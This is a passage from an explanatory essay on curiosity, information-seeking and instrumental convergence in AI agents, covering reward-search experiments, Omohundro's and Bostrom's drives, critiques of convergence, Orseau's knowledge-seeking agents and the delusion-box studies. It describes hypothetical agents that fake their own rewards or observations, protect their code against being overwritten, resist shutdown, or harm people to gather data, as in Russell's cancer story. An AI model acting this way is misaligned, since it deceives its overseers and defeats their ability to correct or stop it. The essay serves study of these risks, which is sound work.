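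Schmidhuber accepts that an agent with unlimited computation would not need such a built-in reward, because it would work out for itself when learning was useful, as the agents in the previous section do. He argues that real machines could take far too long to discover the value of exploration from scratch, because they have limited computing power and often wait a long time for any outside reward. However, he assumes that understanding the world better never makes a machine worse at its task, and says that this ignores the possibility that curiosity might "kill the cat".

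### Searching for the best reward

Schmidhuber chose his rewards by hand. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, searched for them instead. They kept apart two things that people easily confuse: the reward, which the agent learns to maximise, and the fitness, which is the designer's measure of how well the agent did over its whole life. The best reward function (a rule that assigns a reward to each situation) is

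r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

Here *h* is the life history of an agent that learns using the reward function *r*, F(h) is the fitness of that history, and E averages over the environments the agent might face. If the search includes fitness itself as a candidate reward, the best reward it finds will do at least as well as fitness, and may do better.

Their agents were simple programs that learned from experience in a world of 36 squares, divided into four rooms. In the first experiment, food was in one corner and water in another, and their positions differed from one life to the next. The agent gained a point of fitness whenever it ate. Drinking earned no points, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and thirst returned at random, after about ten steps on average.

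Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions on agents that each lived for 75,000 steps. Many did better than any function based only on eating, and all of these better functions also penalised thirst. The best gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty, and −0.01 when it was hungry but not thirsty. Performance peaked at this difference of 0.04. When the penalty for thirst was too large, the agent drank so often that it didn't eat enough.

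The second experiment comes closer to play. The world now had two boxes in different corners, and a closed box contained food. When the agent opened one, it had a single step to eat before the food escaped. The box then stayed open for about ten steps on average. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's life and contained food only for the next 10,000, so nothing the agent did in the first half could earn fitness.

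The best of 54,000 reward functions for this version gave a hungry agent −0.01 when it opened a box and −0.05 the rest of the time. This small difference was enough to make the agent spend the first half of its life opening empty boxes. It learned where they were and how to get from one to the other, so it could start eating as soon as food appeared. The best agent rewarded only for eating had to learn all this after the food arrived. It also tended to wait beside one box, while the agent with the added incentive to open boxes went back and forth and ate from both. Here too, some reward functions encouraged opening boxes too much, and their agents opened boxes even more often but didn't take the time to eat.

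The largest effect came in a later experiment by Singh and colleagues. A simulated bird looked for worms at the ends of three short corridors. Whenever it ate one, another appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors, where the bird could not see it without going there. The bird learned a model of its world, but the model relied only on what the bird could currently observe. It therefore kept predicting food where the bird had found food before. The search could combine a reward for eating with a novelty reward of

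1 − 1/c

where *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. The reward is zero for repeating what it did one step ago and approaches 1 for something it has not done for a long time.

| Reward | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird moved at random | 60.5 |
| Best mix of eating and novelty | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating worms usually got stuck and did far worse than one given no rewards at all. The best mix gave novelty a weight of 0.989 and eating only 0.147. The bird with this mix caught almost 400 times as many worms as the one rewarded only for eating, although its rewards alone would suggest that it was mainly an explorer.

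The novelty reward encouraged the bird to return to any place it had not visited lately, whether or not there was anything to learn there, so it was not curiosity in Schmidhuber's sense. The bird needed this reward because it could not remember which corridors it had just checked. With a better memory, it could have worked out where to look next, and the reward would have been less useful. Singh and colleagues conclude more generally that a major function of such rewards is to make up for an agent's limitations, such as a short life or a poor model of the world. They quote the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who argue that an agent that fully understood cause and effect would do best by wanting only descendants, but that an agent without that understanding can do better by also wanting things like food and sex.

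Singh and colleagues conclude that intrinsic and ordinary rewards differ only in degree. Eating is more closely connected to reproduction than play is, but an animal can want either for its own sake. This fits the distinction between final and instrumental goals, provided we specify whose goals they are. Opening boxes was a means to the fitness that the experimenters measured, but it was a final goal for the agent.

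### What selection for success may produce

These experiments suggest that developers who test many versions of a learning system and keep the most successful may end up with one that has a goal besides success. For example, developers might choose among thousands of factory AIs by how many crates each produces in its first simulated month. A version that also has the goal of trying unfamiliar machine settings might win, because it finds the good settings sooner. Developers who looked only at the number of crates would have no reason to notice this additional goal. If they then put the AI in charge of a factory where the best settings were already known, it might keep trying others and produce fewer crates than before.

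Selection would also limit such wants. The agents that drank too much or opened too many boxes lost to those with a better balance, so the winning factory AI probably wouldn't neglect crates during training. But the right balance depends on the environment and on the learner's weaknesses. A taste for novelty that suits a forgetful bird could waste a lot of time in a bird with a good memory. The same might happen to an AI that became more capable while its rewards stayed the same.

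How long an added reward influences an agent depends partly on how developers add it. Some bonuses, called shaping rewards, can speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best, and their influence fades as the agent learns. The influence of a shaping reward for opening boxes might have faded before the food arrived. The most successful rewards in these experiments were permanent, so the agent always had a reason to open boxes.

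The worm counts from these experiments are limited evidence about AI in general. Singh and colleagues designed worlds in which exploring and playing would help, and gave the search the inputs it needed, such as a record of which boxes were open. They set the boxes to close slowly enough that running between them worked better than waiting. Their search also compared whole reward functions, whereas developers more often choose one reward and train a single system on it. The experiments did not test whether a system trained that way would come to value exploration for its own sake.

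## Information, skill and money as instrumental goals, since 2007

An agent can also explore or practise without liking either, if it concludes that doing so will help it achieve another goal. In 2007 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro began asking what a capable AI of this kind would do, whatever its final goal. He proposed a short list of "drives", tendencies that an AI will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them.

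### What is on the lists

Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, named four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. He described the creativity drive as leading to new concepts, algorithms, theorems, devices and processes, which makes it close to a drive for knowledge. The summary of his better-known paper, *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), omits this drive, and the only knowledge it includes is an AI's knowledge of itself. In that summary, Omohundro predicted that AIs would model how they themselves work, improve themselves, clarify and protect their goals, avoid harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently.

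Bostrom's 2012 list of instrumental goals has five items: survival, keeping the same final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. He puts information under cognitive enhancement because both help an agent make better decisions. The qualifications described earlier about useless knowledge and expert advice apply here too.

He also doubts that agents would correct all their mistakes. Suppose an agent is 60% sure that it will rain tomorrow and also 60% sure that it won't. It would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't, losing 20 cents whatever the weather. Philosophers use such examples to argue that beliefs should obey the rules of probability. But an agent that never meets such a bookmaker, or that refuses all bets, loses little by having inconsistent beliefs and saves the effort of fixing them.

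Bostrom makes one large exception for an AI that might become the first superintelligence and whose goals have no natural upper limit. Such an AI could gain the power to shape the whole future by becoming more intelligent, so it would value cognitive enhancement very highly.

Neither list mentions practice. Skill could fall under self-improvement, cognitive enhancement or technology, but an AI might acquire it without practice. Bostrom imagines software agents that swap memories and download skills.

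Bostrom also leaves out money. The resources he discusses are things like matter, energy, space and time, which a superintelligence without rivals could use directly. Readers who discussed his book *Superintelligence* in 2014 noticed that he had left out goals that depend on other people, such as wealth and social influence. Money is useful for almost any purpose in a society that trades, but an AI more powerful than everyone else combined would have little need to buy anything.

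The same discussion distinguished two ways a goal can be convergent. It can be useful to agents with many different final goals, or useful in many different situations. Information can have either property without the other. A street map of Lisbon helps with almost any errand in Lisbon but is no use elsewhere, while a method for calculating pi works anywhere but serves few goals. One reader proposed adding curiosity to Bostrom's list, along with patience, caution and attention to reputation, though curiosity as a means to other goals would really be information-seeking.

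### How money, information and skill differ

| | Money | Information | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange | Buys almost anything on sale | Hard to sell without giving it away | Earns money through work |
| Copying | One dollar buys one dollar's worth | Cheap to copy | Slow to pass between people, quick between copies of a program |
| Decay | Loses value through inflation | Prices go out of date in days, theorems never do | People forget, and tasks change |
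| Range of use | Many goals, wherever people trade | From a single decision to all of physics | From one machine to planning in general |
| Other parties | Needs someone who will accept it | Often needs none | May need an opponent or a teacher |

Information is hard to sell because buyers can't judge its value until they hear it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. An agent preparing for unknown future needs may therefore prefer to hold money.

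Being able to copy information and skills makes them more valuable, especially for an AI. Suppose a $1,000 test would reveal an oven setting that saves $10 per factory. An AI that runs one factory should not pay for the test, but an AI that runs 1,000 factories with the same oven should, because it would save $10,000. The same holds for a skill that one copy of a program can learn for all the others. Cash lacks this advantage because the AI can spend each dollar only once. In another paper, Omohundro includes replication among the drives, and an AI that made many copies of itself would have more reason to invest in information and skills they could all use.

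People can easily overestimate how much it matters that money has many uses. Suppose $100 is worth 10 crates to any factory, while a manual for one model of oven is worth 50 crates to the one factory in ten that has this oven and nothing to the others. Someone sending a present to an unknown factory should send the money, because the manual is worth only 5 crates on average. But a factory AI with the right oven should choose the manual. People who try to predict an AI without knowing its goals are in the sender's position, so they tend to think of all-purpose things like money, whereas the AI knows what it wants. Every factory might prefer a manual for its own oven to $100, even though no single manual would suit most factories.

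### Why an agent that seeks information may still seek money

Gathering information and practicing a skill may require sensors, computing time, laboratory space or access to records, and an agent without these may have to earn money first. In the original factory example, measuring led to 17 crates a day and earning enough to replace both machines led to 14. Suppose the factory has no sensors, and the AI has to take a side contract to rent some, which reduces output by 2 crates a day. Measuring then leads to 15 crates, so it is still the best plan, but the plan begins with earning money. If the contract reduces output by 4 crates, measuring leads to only 13, and the AI should earn enough to replace both machines instead. In either case, an observer would see the AI looking for paid work during the first week.

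An AI whose only goal is to find something out can need enormous resources. AI pioneer Marvin Minsky speculated that an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, might turn the Earth into supercomputers. Bostrom describes an AI that cares only about what happens on its home planet but would still have reason to collect resources from the rest of the universe, partly to build computers that could calculate how to use the planet better.

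Research and practice also take time. *Instrumental Convergence*, from the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, predicts that a superintelligence would want better technology and more intelligence as means to almost any goal, and would probably build research facilities early. It also predicts that a superintelligence would prefer fast plans, because slow ones have more chances to go wrong. These predictions conflict when research takes a long time. Practice can delay a plan in the same way, and it is worthwhile only if the agent uses the skill often enough afterwards.

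The idea that an AI would seek information instead of money is most plausible when the AI can investigate but cannot trade. For example, an office assistant program might be able to read thousands of its owner's documents but not open a bank account. The idea is also plausible when nobody sells the answer the AI needs, as with the oven that wobbles on Tuesdays.

### The agent that keeps checking its paperclips

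Even Bostrom's agent that wants only 32 paperclips can always use more information about whether it has succeeded. Suppose that, after making them, it thinks there is a 1% chance of a fault, such as a miscount or a weak clip. Each check has an even chance of finding any remaining fault, and the agent corrects what it finds.

| Check | Chance of a fault before | Chance of a fault after | Gain in percentage points |
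|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.25 |
| Third | 0.25% | 0.125% | 0.125 |
| Fourth | 0.125% | 0.0625% | 0.0625 |

If each check has a 0.1% chance of bending a good clip beyond repair, the agent stops after three checks, because a fourth would do more harm than good. If checks have no downside, it never stops, because the gain from each check keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

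After a few checks, the agent would look for independent instruments. Suppose that 0.2 points of the original 1% come from the possibility that its ruler is wrong. Measuring again with the same ruler cannot reduce this part. After three checks the other 0.8 points have fallen to 0.1, so a fourth check would remove 0.05 points, while an accurate new ruler would remove 0.2. Later the agent would perhaps try to understand better how instruments fail, and it might take a job to pay for new ones. An agent with a very modest goal could therefore end up studying metallurgy, seeking money and asking for access to other people's laboratories.

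However, if the agent also valued saving the electricity used by each check at a thousandth of a percentage point, it would stop after nine checks.

### Enough knowledge or as much as possible

The paperclip agent is a useful test of an objection by the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that an action helps with a goal only in comparison with some other action. On the version of this view that uses probabilities, doing A instead of B promotes a goal G if

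P(G | A) > P(G | B)

A harmless claim can sound frightening when it leaves out the comparison. For example, a man with almost any goal has a reason to cook and eat people rather than poison. This should worry his neighbours only if they expect him to have no other choice.

Sharadin sees the same mistake in arguments about resources. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with extreme resources than with none, but an AI will rarely face that choice, and we could make it rarer still by guaranteeing every agent a basic income. The claim that would imply danger is that almost any goal is easier to achieve with extreme resources than with moderate ones. Sharadin thinks this is false, because someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with $1 as with $1 million.

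The same reasoning applies to knowledge. Someone who wants gum needs to know where the shop is and when it opens, but knowing the shop's accounts and the owner's medical history would not help. If Sharadin is right, an AI with ordinary tasks and good access to ordinary information would have little reason to seek secrets. "Information instead of money" also states its comparison explicitly, so we can test it for one goal and one set of prices at a time.

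Defenders of convergence could apply the paperclip argument here too. An agent that wants gum could use $1 million to make sure that the shop stays open, that the gum is real and that nobody takes it away. Its probability of success would then be slightly higher than with $1, which is all that Sharadin's definition requires. But this shows only that the agent has a very weak reason to want the million, and Sharadin suspects that such reasons, where they exist, are usually very weak. The agent would also have to acquire the million first, which would take longer than the shop stays open.

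Some goals, such as curing cancer and perhaps predicting the weather a month ahead, need more than a moderate amount of knowledge. An AI with a goal like this has reason to keep learning long after it knows what its users know.

### Useful things that an agent does not pursue

Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that Bostrom moves too quickly from the claim that something would be useful to have to the claim that an intelligent agent will pursue it. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his goals, but he is not going to try to become one because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. Most adults, for example, would benefit from being more intelligent, but they spend little effort on it because other uses of their time benefit them more.

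Some people reply that everything would have smaller downsides for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a downside is whatever the agent doesn't want, so we can't know that its downsides are small without knowing its desires. This seems too strong about information, because a system that reads a thousand pages in a second gives up less of whatever else it could be doing than a person who needs a week to read them. The system might still not want to read those particular pages, however fast it could do so.

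Such objections are central to the philosopher David Thorstad's argument in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He says that money would help with many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, other people and the rule of law. He separates three claims that discussions of convergence often treat as one. The weakest is that power would help agents achieve many different goals. A stronger claim is that many agents will pursue power. The strongest, which is needed to conclude that AI threatens humanity, is that they will pursue it far enough to disempower everyone permanently.

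We can divide claims about information in the same way. One claim is that a patient's records might help an AI with its work, another is that the AI might ask the hospital for them, and a third is that it might break into the hospital's computers to get them. Evidence that the records would help is not evidence that the AI would break in, because breaking in also depends on what else the AI cares about.

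A story by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which Thorstad discusses, shows how dangerous the pursuit of information could be. People ask a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within hours it has read all the biomedical literature and thought of millions of compounds to try. Within weeks it has given every living person several tumours, because this is the fastest way to test them. The AI seeks experimental results rather than money or political power, and it uses human bodies to get them.

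Thorstad doubts that an advanced AI would take an instruction so literally. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that he describes as far from the best, what it would do if it were a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It suggested sensible strategies and rejected infecting people because this would cause unnecessary harm. This is some evidence that an AI trained on human writing would understand why the plan is wrong, but much weaker evidence about what an AI would do during a long task with tools, when nobody has asked it a moral question.

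### Whether random goals favour learning

Most arguments for convergence include the claim that "most" goals would lead to the same behaviour, but no method for counting goals. Gallow makes "most" precise with an imaginary superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are random. Each complete way the world might turn out gets a random score, independent of the others. Sia may care how something happens as well as what the result is, so she might prefer a world in which she never measured anything.

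Under these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans. But Gallow finds three biases when Sia has several plans to choose from. In many decisions, she tends to keep her present desires. She also tends to choose actions that leave less to chance and actions that give her more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards cognitive enhancement, technology or resources.

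The bias against chance comes from averaging. An action with one certain result has that result's score, which may be very high or very low. An action with many possible results has an average score, which is usually near the middle and so is less often the highest. If the scores follow the same bell curve, the spread of an action's expected utility is proportional to

√(Σ P(w)²)

where P(w) is the probability that the action leads to world *w*. This is 1 for a certain result, about 0.71 for two equally likely results and about 0.32 for ten. Gallow thinks it may count against cognitive enhancement, because Sia cannot predict what she would choose once she was more intelligent.

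Gathering information can be the more likely choice. Suppose Sia runs the factory, where the fault again has a 60% chance of being in the press and a 40% chance of being in the oven. She can measure first or replace a machine at once. Which machine is at fault, which one she replaces and whether she measures together give eight possible worlds. Measuring leaves no more to chance, because the fault is equally uncertain beforehand either way, but it lets her choose differently after each reading. If all eight worlds get random scores from the same bell curve, she measures first about 57% of the time. With ten equally likely faults and ten machines to choose from, she does so over 99% of the time.

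This result is surprisingly strong, given that the agent may have no interest in crates. It also illustrates a common reply to Gallow, that most winning plans may begin with the same step even if any two complete plans are equally likely to win. With ten machines, only ten plans skip the measurement, while ten billion start with it, because Sia can choose any of ten replacements after each of ten possible readings. Critics expect the same of plans that begin by improving technology or intelligence, although in that case the bias against chance may count against such plans.

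The result would change if measuring had an effect that Sia reliably disliked. It also depends on the assumption that her scores for different worlds are unrelated, which is unrealistic because an agent that likes a world with 100 crates will usually like a similar world with 101. Developers also train an AI for particular tasks rather than drawing its goals at random, and Gallow accepts that this may make the AI more likely to want to do those tasks than to want something arbitrary.

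Even an agent with a simple goal may sometimes give up resources to avoid information. Gallow describes a Sia who wants only paperclips and follows evidential decision theory, like the agent that refused to look inside the box in Newcomb's problem. An infallible predictor has already given her 100 paperclips if it foresaw that she would later hand over one. It will tell her what it predicted unless she first gives up 90. Once she knows the prediction, she will see no reason to hand over the one, so she can expect to end up with nothing. If she gives up the 90 and stays ignorant, she hands over the one and keeps 9. An agent that could commit itself in advance would listen to the prediction, hand over one paperclip anyway and keep 99.

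### What happens when we count options

Thorstad also examines well-known theorems that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. Turner and his colleagues model an agent's situation as a network of states, each with a reward, and rearrange the rewards among the states in every possible way. For most arrangements, the agent does at least as well by moving to a part of the network that keeps more options open. Shutdown is a state that leads only to itself, so it is rarely the best place to go.

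The agent in this model already knows where every move leads and can make each one perfectly, so it has nothing to learn or practise. The theorems therefore do not show that an agent would seek knowledge or skill. They might apply indirectly, since a new skill can open up new options.

Thorstad objects that the number of options is a poor guide to what an agent will do. He imagines adding Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can enter but never leave. Each state is a harmless activity such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, most ways of assigning rewards will favour entering it. If this predicted what agents do, we could make dangerous AIs harmless by telling them about Dreamland, which is hard to believe. More plausibly, a sophisticated agent would notice that the states are all much alike and would not care how many there were.

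Counting facts has the same weakness as counting options. A billion random digits contain far more information, measured in bits, than an oven's repair manual, but a factory AI that wanted information only as a means to other goals would choose the manual.

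## Agents that want only knowledge, 2011 to 2021

An agent whose only goal is information might choose the billion random digits over the oven manual, depending on what its designer meant by information. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) described such an agent and placed it halfway between two older ideals, Solomonoff induction and AIXI. Solomonoff induction is a method of prediction that uses every computer program that could have produced the observations so far and gives shorter programs more weight. AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, predicts in much the same way and takes the actions it expects to bring the most reward. Orseau's agent also predicts and acts, but it needs no rewards or teacher because its only final goal is to learn about its environment. No computer could run any of the three exactly, since each would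 have to consider infinitely many programs.

### Surprise and information

A knowledge-seeking agent begins with a list of possible environments and a probability for each. It looks for actions whose results would rule out as much of the list as possible. Suppose the list has eight equally likely environments, and each reacts to the agent in a fixed way. An experiment that has one result in four of them and a different result in the other four gives the agent one bit of information, so three well-chosen experiments identify the true environment.

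In a world without chance, an observation that the agent thought unlikely is one that most of its hypotheses got wrong. The agent can therefore learn as much as possible by looking for surprises. Orseau's agent of 2011 does this, and later authors call it entropy-seeking. It prefers plans with a high value of

entropy-seeking value = E[−log₂ ξ(o)]

Here *o* is the series of observations the agent would have made by some future step, ξ(o) is the probability it assigned to that series beforehand, and E is the average over every series it might observe.

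This agent mistakes noise for knowledge. In an interview with MIRI, a research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, Orseau said that it might stare at a detuned television forever. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, replaced surprise with information gain, the amount by which an observation changes the agent's beliefs:

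information-seeking value = Σᵥ w(v) × Σₒ v(o) log₂[v(o) / ξ(o)]

Here *v* ranges over the possible environments, w(v) is the probability the agent currently assigns to each, and v(o) is the probability that environment *v* would produce the observations *o*. The logarithm compares how well the environment predicts the observations with how well the agent does. If every environment predicts the same thing, the agent has nothing to learn and the value is zero. The formula is Lindley's measure of an experiment, applied to the agent's uncertainty about which environment it is in.

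Suppose the agent can toss three coins. It knows that one coin is fair. Another always lands on the same side, but the agent doesn't know which side. The last lands on one side 80% of the time, and the agent doesn't know which side that is either.

| Coin | Value to an entropy-seeker | Value to an information-seeker |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | 1 bit per toss, forever | Nothing |
| Always the same side | 1 bit for the first toss, then nothing | 1 bit for the first toss, then nothing |
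| 80% on one side | 1 bit for the first toss, falling to 0.72 bits per toss | 0.28 bits for the first toss, at most 1 bit in total |

With the fair coin, v(o) and ξ(o) are both 0.5, so the toss is worth log₂ 1, or zero bits. With the coin that always lands on the same side, the first result has a true probability of 1, but the agent gave it 0.5, so the toss is worth log₂ 2, or one bit. The first toss of the 80% coin carries 1 bit of surprise, made up of 0.28 bits of information about the coin and 0.72 bits of noise. Environments that react in fixed ways produce no noise, which explains why *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) finds that the two formulas agree for them.

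Given a book of random digits and a manual, an entropy-seeker would read the digits to the end, while an information-seeker that already knew they were random would read the manual. In a simulated grid where one square flashes random colours, an entropy-seeker stays at that square and an information-seeker explores the rest. An agent given Schmidhuber's reward for learning progress ignores static for much the same reason.

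Orseau and his colleagues also showed that the information-seeker learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. A reward-seeker may settle into a routine and learn only its consequences, but a knowledge-seeker can spend all its time exploring because it doesn't have to balance that against collecting rewards.

An entropy-seeker can have trouble even without static. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent with two buttons that could be in either of two equally likely worlds. The first button shows 0 in one world and 1 in the other, but 90% of the time the world ends before the number appears. The second shows 0 in both worlds, and the world ends first only half the time. If the formula counts only the numbers and leaves out the ending, the first button is worth 0.43 bits and the second 0.5, so the agent presses the one that cannot help it tell the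 worlds apart. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, ran into a related problem when they extended AIXI to a wide class of goals, including Orseau's. Some of the agent's hypotheses predict only the beginning of a history, and the designer has to decide whether to treat the point where the predictions stop as death or as ignorance of what comes next.

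### A box that shows whatever the agent likes

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what ideal agents would do if they could falsify their own observations. They imagined a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's senses. The agent writes a program for the box, which can change every observation before it reaches the agent. A factory AI that could rewrite the readings of its own crate counter would have something like a delusion box.

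| Agent | What it wants | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | High rewards | Sets its reward to the maximum |
| Goal-seeker | To observe, soon, that it has reached its goal | Shows itself those observations |
| Prediction-seeker | To predict its next observation correctly | Shows itself something easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeker | Observations that rule out possible environments | Does not use the box consistently |

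The reinforcement learner has to be fairly sure that the box exists before it tries to use it. If it expects an average reward of *r* without the box, on a scale from 0 to 1, it will start using the box by the time its probability that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − r). That is about 67% if *r* is 0.5, and 91% if *r* is 0.9. Ring and Orseau compare using the box to drug use, except that the agent can still reason and still receives other information about the world. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker lose that information because they have to replace what they see.

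An agent can easily fake rewards, but it learns nothing from the box if it wrote the box's program, because it already knows what the box will show. Trying the box might teach the agent that its world contains one. After that, falsified observations rule out no more environments, while the real world still has a lot left to discover. Ring and Orseau make this argument for an ideal agent that already knows how the world will respond and chooses whatever would be most informative to an agent that doesn't. They expect an agent that has to learn to end up behaving similarly. Orseau told MIRI that knowledge might be the only non-trivial goal that an agent cannot fake, though he was not completely sure.

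Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" supported by "arguments", with proofs only where they could find them. Hibbard (2012) remarked in *Model-based Utility Functions* that the arguments about the other three agents look formal but are not complete proofs. He also thought the knowledge-seeker's goal was too specialised to help designers who want an AI to do something else.

Hibbard's own solution is to give the agent a goal about the world instead of about its observations. He uses his dogs as an example. They were out of sight as he wrote, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and so judged that they were reasonably happy. Because he wanted them to be well, he had a reason to avoid delusions that would stop him from knowing how they were. In the same way, a factory AI that wanted crates to exist would not rewrite its counter, because it would then lose track of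 how many there were. It would protect its sources of information in order to make crates. Hibbard worked through two simple examples of such agents and did not prove that the approach works in general. Still, his examples suggest that an AI can have a reason to leave the box alone without wanting knowledge as an end.

The claim that nobody can fake knowledge also depends on unlimited computation. Ring and Orseau's agent instantly computes everything that its program for the box implies. A real system could program the box to display the next million digits of a difficult calculation without being able to predict them. If it measured learning by its own surprise, these digits might occupy it for a long time, although it would learn nothing from them about the world outside.

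### When the agent can die

Ring and Orseau then put the agent's code inside the environment, where something else could overwrite it. For comparison, they added a survival agent, which wants only to keep its original code. This agent stops exploring in some environments. If an action temporarily erases its code, it eventually gives up that action for good, so it would never find out if the action became harmless.

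The reinforcement learner behaves in the same way. Suppose something might replace its code with a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and receives no reward. As long as the original code is intact, the agent can use the box to set its reward to 1, so it receives 1 if it survives and 0 if it doesn't. It then has no reason to do anything except protect itself. The goal-seeker may also try to protect itself so that it can keep its illusions, perhaps by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. The prediction-seeker has a harder choice, because it can watch for danger only by letting in observations that it might fail to predict.

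The knowledge-seeker also tries to survive, since the simpleton would not choose informative actions. But it values survival only as a means to knowledge, and it would learn almost nothing if it only kept itself safe. Ring and Orseau describe it as more timid than before but still interested in the outside world. They conclude that it may be the best design for an artificial general intelligence, because it is the only one of the four agents that behaves as its designers intended. But an agent can follow its design and still care about people only as something to study. It would also be hard to switch off, because it could learn nothing afterwards.

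### How learning runs out

An information-seeking agent that starts with 1,024 equally likely environments can gain at most 10 bits in its lifetime, because 10 bits identify one environment out of 1,024. The amount it can learn is also limited when the list of possible environments is infinite, provided its initial uncertainty about them, measured as entropy, is finite.

Many unknown quantities are continuous, though, such as the exact temperature at which a glaze starts to crack. The agent can always measure these more precisely, but each measurement adds less than the last. After *n* observations, the range of values that the agent still finds plausible is usually proportional to 1/√n. One more observation narrows the range slightly, and the information gained is the logarithm of the narrowing:

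gain per parameter = ½ ln((n + 1) / n) ≈ 1 / (2n)

A source with *k* unknown parameters therefore yields about k/(2n) nats per observation, where one nat is about 1.44 bits. For a source with 1,000 unknown parameters:

| Observations so far | Gain from the next one, in nats |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.05 |
| 100,000 | 0.005 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005 |

The total keeps growing, but every tenfold increase in observations adds about 1,150 nats. The agent has to make 90,000 more observations to get from the first row of the table to the second, and 900,000 more to get from the second to the third.

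This approximation is standard in statistics, but it holds only under several conditions. The source of the observations must stay the same. If an oven slowly wears out, for example, old readings go out of date and the gain may level off instead of falling further. Once the agent knows the parameters, earlier observations must not help it predict later ones. The agent must have the right kind of model, and its initial beliefs must not rule out the true values. The predictions must change smoothly with each parameter, and every parameter must affect what the agent sees. There must also be many more observations than parameters.

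Under these conditions, the agent would move on long before it knew everything about a source. After a million readings from an oven with 1,000 unknown parameters, the next reading would give the agent 0.0005 nats of information. The next reading from a press with 10 unknown parameters would give it ten times as much if it had taken only 1,000 readings from the press. Such an agent might look easily distracted, because it would keep leaving complicated things it knew well for simpler ones it knew less well.

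A pure knowledge-seeker would keep taking measurements even when each one taught it very little. A factory AI stops measuring when making crates becomes a better use of its time, but the knowledge-seeker has no other goal. If 0.0005 nats is the most it can gain, it will take the millionth reading as readily as the first.

### Exploration that kills the agent

Some designs combine reward-seeking with information-seeking. BayesExp, a reward-seeker, explores like an information-seeker whenever it expects to learn more than a certain amount, and lowers this threshold over time. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents another such agent, Inq, which is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. Both explore less over time because there is less left to learn, but neither ever stops completely.

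Inq is "strongly asymptotically optimal" if it cares little enough about the distant future. This means that in any environment a computer could simulate, it eventually does as well as any agent could from the same position. BayesExp achieves a weaker version, in which its shortfall from the best possible performance disappears only on average over time. An agent that has fallen into a trap still satisfies these guarantees if no agent could do better from there. *AIXIjs* (2017) had already warned that in an uncertain world with traps, an agent can be asymptotically optimal only if it explores boldly enough to fall into them.

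Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved a general version in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They assume that nothing the agent could do in its real environment would bring it close to the maximum reward forever. Under that assumption, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it never again has a recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. They count this as a loss of capacity because almost anything can be dangerous in the real world, and they give the example of a pen, which a patient in a mental hospital could use for self-harm. A slightly weaker theorem covers agents like BayesExp.

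The proof shows that the agent has to try everything again and again:

1. Suppose the agent meets some situation infinitely often but tries a certain action there only a finite number of times, say five.
2. There is a possible environment that has matched everything the agent has seen, but in which a sixth try would bring the maximum reward forever.
3. An agent that never makes the sixth try would fail in that environment, so it would not be asymptotically optimal.
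4. The agent must therefore repeat the action without end, and the same goes for any planned series of actions.
5. If each try has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 100 tries is at most 37%, and its chance of surviving 1,000 is about 1 in 23,000.

One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could not settle the question. Unlike him, an asymptotically optimal agent would have to keep testing the possibility by jumping.

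An agent that only wants rewards can avoid this by permanently giving up on an uncertain option, as the slot-machine player did. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent that can always get a reward of ½ from one action. Another action gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that this time never comes. The uncertain action is worth trying at the start. If the agent tries it again at step 100 and still gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward drops to 1 in 103, and an agent that cares mostly about the near future stops exploring. AIXI can stop in the same way, which is one reason it isn't asymptotically optimal. It may miss much better rewards as a result, though it may also survive longer.

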